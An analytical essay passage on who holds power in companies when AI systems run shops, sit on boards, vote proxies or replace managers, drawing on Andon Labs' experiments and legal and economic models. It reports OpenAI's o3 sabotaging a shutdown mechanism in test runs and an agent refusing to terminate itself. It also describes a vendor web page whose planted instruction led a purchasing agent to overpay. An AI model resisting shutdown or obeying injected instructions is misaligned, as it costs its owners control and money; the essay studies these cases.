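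The agents' mistakes are better evidence. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up the café's electricity and internet and got a permit for outdoor seating, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Andon Labs suspected that the agent lost track of old orders once they no longer fitted into the text that the model could process at one time.

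The café still did not turn a profit with a newer model. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), Mona had stopped ordering fresh food over the summer to avoid waste, and customers who came for lunch left again. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

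### Who was in charge of Andon Market?

Petersson's description of these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*) is misleading, as a decision in August 2026 shows.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee at the shop had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said they would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical.

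Andon Labs had the power under the agenda test, because it raised the question after Luna had left it unresolved for months. Luna's influence is harder to judge. By Dahl's measure, it depends on whether Andon Labs would have kept the worker if Luna had recommended doing so, and nobody tested that.

Luna had more influence over decisions that nobody reviewed in advance. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

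Some power also passed to the employees. One said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna, the AI manager, forgot things. Another, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), felt he was almost running the store himself while the AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Like Galbraith's specialists, he knew things his manager could not easily check.

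Luna's public image suggests much more authority. In an interview with Sherwood News, the agent claimed to own the store and accepted the title of "de facto CEO". Andon Market's website calls the store an "AI-owned boutique". But Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing. That is too harsh, since Andon Labs has been open about the agents' failures, but the company does have a product to sell, an agent called Pion that it announced in September and says can run any company without human help.

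Lichtenberg also reports that another Andon Labs agent refused when a Fortune employee asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a person. Because the request did not come from the agent's owners, the refusal does not show that the agent could resist them. An agent that gave way to anyone who asked would be as easy to remove as Seymour Cash was. A better test would be for Andon Labs itself to try to replace an agent that had a reason to stay.

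### AI systems with seats on boards

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board and would vote on investments. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies, such as their funding and clinical trials, to predict which would succeed. Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director, and the firm later described it as an observer. But the human directors had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported the deal.

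If the directors kept to that agreement, VITAL had some influence, because its analysis could stop an investment. In Herman's terms, it constrained the firm but did not control it. The directors could cancel the agreement at any time, and people chose which data VITAL analysed.

In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named an AI system called Tang Yu rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made a system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in 2025 that a system called SKAI would be a voting member of its board. But the government owns the fund and chooses the board, so it can take the vote away.

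These titles are poor evidence of authority. Better evidence would be a case in which the human executives opposed the system's decision and the decision stood.

An AI system running a company could also perform well and still be easy to dismiss. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge reported a simulation in which 344 people and the model GPT-4o took the role of chief executive of a car company. GPT-4o outperformed the best human players on most measures, but it coped badly with sudden shocks, and the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students.

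### Why a director has to be a person

Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person (cited in Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). An AI system therefore cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation, but the board can let one do much of the work of management.

The directors remain responsible for supervising that work. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, or on other carefully chosen people whom they reasonably believe to be experts. An AI system is not a person, so directors who act directly on its advice may have weaker protection than those who act on an officer's report.

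The British rule is looser, because section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only that at least one director be a natural person and allows companies to be the other directors. Parliament passed a rule in 2015 that would generally require all directors to be natural persons, but the government had still not brought it into force ten years later. An AI system is neither a natural person nor a company, so it cannot be a director itself, but a company could serve as a director and do whatever the system recommended.

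British law also recognises "shadow directors", people whose instructions the directors usually follow. If the instructions came from software, a court would probably look for the person behind it.

The natural-person rule determines who has to answer for a decision, but it cannot ensure that this person made it. If an AI system prepared every board paper and three human directors approved all of its proposals within a minute, the company would comply with the rule, but it would be hard to find a decision the directors had made themselves.

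### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that an AI system could control a company without being a director. His argument concerns limited liability companies, which have "members" instead of shareholders and do not need a board. A contract called the operating agreement sets most of their rules. The argument has four steps:

1. A person forms a limited liability company and becomes its only member.
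2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program determines.
3. She transfers the program, and perhaps some money, to the company.
4. She resigns as a member, and the agreement provides that the company will continue without her.

The company could then own property and sign contracts, with the program making its decisions and no human owner to overrule it.

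One objection is that company law generally expects a company to have members. Under the uniform act that many American states have adopted, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Delaware's statute also dissolves a company that has lost its last member unless someone takes over the membership. To satisfy such rules, Bayern proposes having two companies own each other, so that each always has a member, though not a human one.

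Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI and legal personality, argued in 2018 that courts would probably not accept Bayern's reading, because the people who drafted these statutes did not mean to give software legal rights. A judge might also treat the founder as still responsible. Bayern's argument is stronger if judges read the statutes literally, but legislatures could prevent software from gaining rights this way by requiring at least one human member at the end of every chain of ownership.

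Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted that algorithms could control companies and was alarmed by the prospect. Davis quotes his view that competition between states for company registrations makes regulating such companies "virtually impossible". Davis is less pessimistic. He thinks corporate law could require companies to disclose their owners and directors, so that an AI system could not be a proprietor.

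Arbel and colleagues propose a different kind of company, which AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. Each "A-corp" would have a digital certificate, and nothing done without it would bind the company. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. An A-corp would therefore separate ownership from management, much as Berle and Means's companies did. Bayern's company would have management but no human owner, and any human power over it would belong to whoever wrote its agreement or could switch off its computers.

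### AI on the shareholders' side

Fund managers have also begun using AI to decide how to vote. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business had stopped using proxy advisers for its American votes. Instead, an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to the firm's portfolio managers. Brian Daly of the SEC said in 2026 that investment advisers could use AI for proxy votes.

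The portfolio managers can still reject Proxy IQ's recommendations, so its role is closer to VITAL's than to a chief executive's. But they may not examine many of the thousands they receive. If they looked closely at 5 per cent of 30,000 proposals, the recommendations would in effect determine the votes on the other 28,500.

Votes cast with an AI system depend mainly on the instructions people give it. If JPMorgan told its system to oppose any director with more than five board seats and then lowered the limit to four, that change could lead the firm to oppose hundreds more directors. The employees who write such rules have considerable power over the firm's votes, while the clients whose money it invests usually have little say.

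General voting instructions leave more to the model's judgement than specific ones. A rule about board seats is easy to apply, but a rule to support pay that "serves long-term value" has to be interpreted, and the model's developer influences how the model does this. If several fund managers used the same model, its tendencies could move their votes in the same direction, as a proxy adviser's recommendations can.

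This influence would be unusually easy to measure. A fund manager could hide the system's recommendations on a random half of 1,000 proposals and see how its portfolio managers voted. The comparison would include only proposals that the system recommended supporting, because the system might have picked out the better ones. If the portfolio managers supported 55 per cent of these proposals when they saw the recommendation and 45 per cent when it was hidden, the system would have a power of 0.1 over those votes by Dahl's measure.

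## What happens to shareholder power if AI systems replace managers

Managers have power over shareholders mainly because they run the proxy voting process, know more about the business and are hard to replace, and because courts rarely overrule their judgement. An AI system that did their work would not automatically gain any of these advantages. Some could pass to the people who direct the system or to the company that supplies it, and some could return to shareholders. No large company has publicly put an AI system in charge, so the evidence comes from economic models, legal arguments and experience with AI on much smaller tasks.

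### Where the four sources of power would go

An AI system could write to shareholders, answer their questions and collect their proxies. But human directors would still choose the nominees, so this power would stay with the people who direct the system. AI could make it cheaper to oppose them, however. An activist campaign that costs $4 million and adds $70 million to a company's value pays only for a shareholder with more than 5.7 per cent of the shares. If AI systems cut the cost to $400,000, the threshold would be about 0.6 per cent:

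$400,000 ÷ $70,000,000 ≈ 0.6%

Many more shareholders could then afford a campaign. The directors' defence would become cheaper too, and they charge it to the company.

Managers' knowledge would be easier to share once an AI system had it. A chief executive can answer only so many questions, while a system with access to every invoice and maintenance record could answer questions from an auditor or a shareholder as readily as from the board. By default, the directors would set the system's permissions, and they would have good reasons to refuse many requests, since competitors can buy shares too. Shareholders would gain only if the law or the company's rules gave them, or someone acting for them, a right to question the system.

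Burnham expected managers to rule because production needed them, but a threat to stop working is only as strong as the replacement is slow to find. A company that can switch to a rival AI system overnight is hard to threaten. If its human managers have left and its records and tools work with only one system, switching could take months. The system normally cannot go on strike, but its supplier can raise the price or end the contract. The power that comes from being indispensable would therefore pass mainly to the supplier, unless competition made each supplier easy to replace.

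Courts defer to the business judgement of directors rather than software, so directors would keep this protection. Shareholders could gain evidence from the AI system's records, which might show what it recommended and how long the directors spent considering it. Only shareholders who can sue could use this evidence, and Tesla's 3 per cent minimum shareholding would prevent almost all of its shareholders from suing.

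### When owners can write the decisions down

Owners hire managers partly because they cannot foresee every decision. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a manager who buys raw materials. If the owners told him to buy at a set price, he would miss a fall in the market. Telling him to buy at the lowest price would work better, but the cheapest supplier might sell poor materials or be in trouble with its workers or regulators. The owners therefore leave the choice to him.

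Fagan argues that delegating a decision becomes less valuable when it is computable, meaning that someone can calculate the best choice. Owners could then put the rule in the company's charter, its bylaws or a contract and have a machine apply it. His example is a newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects payment without human help. Any remaining manager would be more like a trustee, who protects property, than a director, who takes business risks. The separation of ownership and control would matter less because managers would have less discretion to misuse.

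He does not expect this to happen everywhere, and says unforeseeable change has kept every corporation from eliminating managers' discretion. The argument also works better for owners who hold most of the votes. A founder in that position could settle the newsletter's rules herself. Ten thousand scattered shareholders would find it no easier to agree on them than on a new board, and in a Delaware company the directors normally have to propose changes to the charter. Computable decisions would therefore give more control to owners who already had it, or to the board if no owner did.

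A business that runs on fixed rules may not need its owners either. If the newsletter's ownership records disappeared, the program would go on publishing it and collecting payments. Fagan suggests that the law give a business left without owners to whoever first takes control of it, with a bounty if taking it over would not otherwise be worthwhile.

### Why a chief executive may become harder to dismiss

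An AI system that only advises managers could make them less accountable. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, show how this could happen in a model of a company with a human chief executive. The model works as follows:

1. Shareholders, acting partly through the board, choose the chief executive's bonus and how independent the board will be. A more independent board is more likely to be willing to dismiss her.
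2. She finds a possible deal and assesses it. Nobody knows in advance how able she is or how difficult the deal will be. When she checks her assessment, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding that it is wrong.
3. If it is wrong, she can ask the board for help or consult an AI system in private. The board gives better advice. She does not have time to try the AI system, check its answer and then go to the board.
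4. Asking the board reveals that she failed. Someone who has failed once can solve a third of future problems on average, compared with half for a newcomer, so a board that is willing to dismiss her will do so.
5. She asks for help only if the better chance of a bonus is worth the risk to her job.

The last step can be written as a condition:

(b − a) × bonus ≥ d × value of the job

Here b is the chance that the board can solve a problem she couldn't, a is the chance that the AI system can, and d is the chance that she will lose her job for asking the board.

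Ferreira and Li illustrate the model with figures that correspond to a deal worth $100 million and a job worth $4.8 million to the manager beyond her pay. The board can solve 60 per cent of the problems she cannot.

| | No AI | AI solves 20% of the problems that defeat her | AI also raises her own success rate from 50% to 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a successful deal | $4.0 million | $3.3 million | $2.7 million |
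| Chance of dismissal if she asks for help | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Overall chance of dismissal | 25% | 14% | 8% |

Without AI, the board's help gives the manager a 60 per cent chance of a $4 million bonus, which is worth $2.4 million. A 50 per cent risk of losing a job worth $4.8 million cancels that gain, so it is the highest risk she will accept to ask for help. If an AI system can solve 20 per cent of the problems, the board's help adds only 40 percentage points to her chance of the bonus, and she will stop asking unless the company lowers the risk to her job. A safer job also lets the company motivate her with a smaller bonus, but that makes the board's help worth even less to her.

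The chief executive still goes to the board, so the AI system weakens supervision just by being available. The company loses value because it keeps weak chief executives for longer. The chief executive gains nothing, because her lower pay cancels out her greater security. If the system also makes her better at her job, the company can gain value overall despite the weaker supervision.

Directors can use AI as well. With the $3.3 million bonus, they would have to solve 92 per cent of the problems, instead of 60, for the chief executive to accept the original 50 per cent risk. Replacing a weak chief executive would then matter much less, since the board could rescue most of her deals. In an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira adds that directors are unlikely to benefit from AI more than chief executives do, because chief executives use it daily while most independent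 directors serve part-time.

There is some evidence that AI makes people less willing to ask for help. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people who could see an AI system's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, but less accurately and with more confidence. However, answering a question wrongly in an experiment is very different from hiding a problem from the board.

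The result also depends on her questions to the AI system staying secret. If the company kept records of them and could penalise her for hiding a problem, she would have less to gain from avoiding the board. Ferreira and Li accept that such records would help, but they assume that contracts cannot cover decisions this complex. They also assume that the board gives better advice than the AI system. Once the AI system's advice is at least as good, she never asks the board, and making the board friendlier has no effect.

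Shareholders choose the board in this model, so they keep their power by the selection test. They protect the chief executive so that she will speak openly, whereas Means's managers protected themselves. The model therefore explains why shareholders might accept a weaker board, but it does not explain how they could lose control of the board.

In one extension, Ferreira and Li let the AI system find deals itself, which comes closer to replacing the manager. At first, the company has to pay her more so that she does the work instead of secretly leaving it to the system. Once the system is good enough, the company stops paying her a bonus for effort, and the board stops supervising her. Ferreira and Li consider this case less realistic.

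### Agents without interests of their own

Jensen and Meckling traced agency costs to managers who pursue their own interests. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that much of the agency problem would remain if AI systems replaced managers, even though an AI system has no use for a manager's perks. In his example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The instruction does not specify what the agent may sell, to whom, or how it may advertise, so the agent has to interpret it. If an AI agent does this badly, the cause is often incompetence, which a bonus cannot fix, rather than the disloyalty that may explain a human agent's failure.

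*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes three ways in which an agent without interests can still depart from its owner's wishes. The instructions may be incomplete, the agent may act on information that the owner would have rejected, and the owner may see the results without seeing how the agent reached them. In one example, a manufacturer lets an agent place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. One vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and pays 20 per cent above the market price forty times before the monthly review.

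The manufacturer did not want these purchases, and the agent gained nothing from them. By Dahl's measure, the vendor had power over the manufacturer. When AI systems replace managers, some of the managers' power may therefore go to outsiders who can mislead the systems, as the reporters did with Anthropic's vending machine.

Errors can also build up when agents delegate to each other. If each step has a 97 per cent chance of preserving the owner's intention, the share lost after k steps is:

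loss = 1 − 0.97ᵏ

A loss of 3 per cent at each step, a rate chosen for illustration rather than measured, comes to about 14 per cent after five steps and 26 per cent after ten.

Since pay cannot motivate an AI agent, Darapaneni and colleagues rely on built-in limits and human review. They compare the cost of reviewing a decision with the expected harm if nobody reviews it, and assume that unreviewed errors spread. If a review costs $10 and the expected harm is $3, about 78 per cent of decisions go unreviewed in their model. At $8 of expected harm, the share falls to 8 per cent, and above $10 a person reviews every decision.

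A decision to close a factory would clearly go to a person under this rule, but that person may not be able to judge it. Kolt warns that relying too heavily on human oversight is impractical and defeats the purpose of using AI agents. Other AI systems could check the decision, but they can fail in the same ways as the system that made it.

### AI managers that choose their successors

Arbel and colleagues think that AI managers would be easier to govern if they had property to lose. Their proposed A-corp would have human owners, but an AI manager would decide which other AI systems could act for the company. The manager would need money and computing power to achieve any goal, so it would have a reason to guard the company's assets, obey laws that carry fines, and share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies whose AI managers chose badly would waste their resources and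 fail.

The companies that survived would mostly pursue the goals of their senior AI managers. Arbel and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the threat of damages can deter a company with stable goals. Kolt is more worried about agents that value their own money, because such agents could have a conflict of interest with the people they work for.

For shareholders, the arrangement looks a lot like Means's management control. Each AI manager would appoint others that shared its aims, which might differ from the shareholders'. The shareholders' power would then depend on whether they could revoke the digital certificate that lets the manager act for the company.

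Owners cannot assume that an AI manager would give up control when told to. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions mentioned shutting down the machine instead of the model itself.

### Whether owning capital will be enough

The blogger L Rudolf L expects ownership to become more important. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) argues that money is currently a poor way to buy talent, because able people are scarce, hard to recognise, and often unwilling to work for someone else's goals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let anyone with enough money buy as much skilled work as they wanted. If that is right, managers would lose one of their main advantages over owners.

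The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). He compares future human owners with the landed aristocracy, which was rich when industrialisation began but lost its dominance to people who used capital better. Owners who could not understand what AI systems were doing with their money would come to depend on those systems.

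*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, companies and governments will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Shares would then be a poor safeguard, because shareholders depend on governments to enforce their rights.

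These views could both be right, because they address different questions. L Rudolf L compares people who own capital with people who live by their work, and worries that existing fortunes will become entrenched. Millidge and Kulveit's group ask whether owners will still decide what their capital does. Anthropic's public shareholders, for example, could become much richer while having almost no say in the company.

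The history of large companies partly supports each side. American shareholders have collected dividends for generations without running the business. But courts enforced their rights throughout that time, and the governments behind those courts depended on citizens' work and taxes. That history is therefore a weak guide to an economy that doesn't need citizens' work or taxes.

If AI systems replace managers, shareholders become more powerful if they can tell the systems what they want and check that the systems do it, because they no longer need talented managers. Shareholders who can do neither have only replaced one agent they could not control with another.

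### Shareholders who want a plant closed

A hypothetical manufacturer has a human board and an AI system that runs its daily business. Three index fund managers hold 45 per cent of the shares. Holders of 82 per cent of the shares vote, so the three cast about 55 per cent of the votes. Each uses software to apply its voting policy. One plant loses $20 million a year. The directors ask shareholders for an advisory vote on closing it, and 70 per cent of the votes are in favour. The AI system forecasts that demand will recover within two years and advises against closing the plant, and the directors keep it open.

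The fund managers have the power on the selection test because together they can replace the directors, who can replace the AI system. The savers whose money is in the funds can do neither. The whole board could lose its seats at the next annual meeting if each fund manager's voting policy is to oppose directors who ignore a majority vote, but the directors are safe if the policy is to support them unless there has been fraud. Much of the power over who sits on the board therefore belongs to the few employees who write these policies.

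The shareholders lost the conflict over the plant, but it is less clear who won. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that the directors would keep the plant open if the AI system advised it, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. Dahl measures power as the difference between these probabilities, so the system had a power of 0.6 over the decision. If the directors had already made up their minds and only wanted an excuse, the system had no power over the decision, because its advice did not affect what they would do.

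A second conflict would be more informative. The fund managers might elect new directors, who then order the system to close the plant. If the system complied, that would show it could persuade a board but not defy one. If it delayed the closure or found ways around the order, it would have power that an ordinary adviser lacks.

The board's influence over the funds' votes would be easier to measure, because the fund managers could rerun their voting software without the board's recommendation.

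The agenda test may favour the AI system even if the directors think for themselves. The system might evaluate forty plans for the plant, including selling it to a competitor, and show the directors two. The directors could ask for the others, but they would need a reason to suspect that one of them was better. How the supplier trained the system could also affect which plans it shows, for example by making it less likely to recommend layoffs.

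If demand recovers and the plant earns $30 million a year, the shareholders benefit from a decision they opposed. Their gain is evidence that the forecast was good, not that they had power. If the directors had closed the plant as the shareholders wished, the shareholders would have had power, even though using it would have lost them those profits.

### Where the comparison with human managers fails

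The manufacturer could tie a human manager's bonus to the plant's profits, but this would not motivate an AI system. The system's supplier does care about money, and if it charges for each task, it may earn more from a company with two plants than from one with a single plant. The directors would therefore need to look for conflicts of interest in the supplier's contract as well as in executives' pay. Kolt also points out that for-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, which do not by default show the single-minded loyalty to users that the law expects of human agents.

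Fama thought managers would behave well to protect their careers. An AI system has no career, but its supplier has a reputation to protect. A supplier with thousands of customers would hardly suffer from a mistaken forecast about one plant, but a fault that appeared at many companies could ruin it. The supplier therefore has a stronger reason to prevent widespread faults than to get any single customer's decision right.

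Dismissal is also less effective when the manager is easy to copy. If the directors shut down one agent and start another from the same model, the new one will probably make similar mistakes. They could switch models, perhaps very quickly, and still depend on AI. After ten years without human managers, the company might have nobody left who knows how to run the plant.

The same model could advise the manufacturer, vote the funds' shares and help audit the accounts. All three checks could then miss the same error in the forecast, even though they would look independent. Copying a model could also help the directors test its advice. They could give a second copy the same records and tell it to make the best case for closing the plant. Few human managers would argue well against their own advice.

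An AI supplier that changes its model, raises its prices or withdraws from an industry affects all its customers there at once, whereas a manager who resigns affects only one company. The manufacturer's shareholders have no vote at the supplier unless they also own its shares. They can protect themselves mainly by electing directors who keep a rival supplier available, store the company's records in a form other systems can use, and employ some people who can still run the plant.
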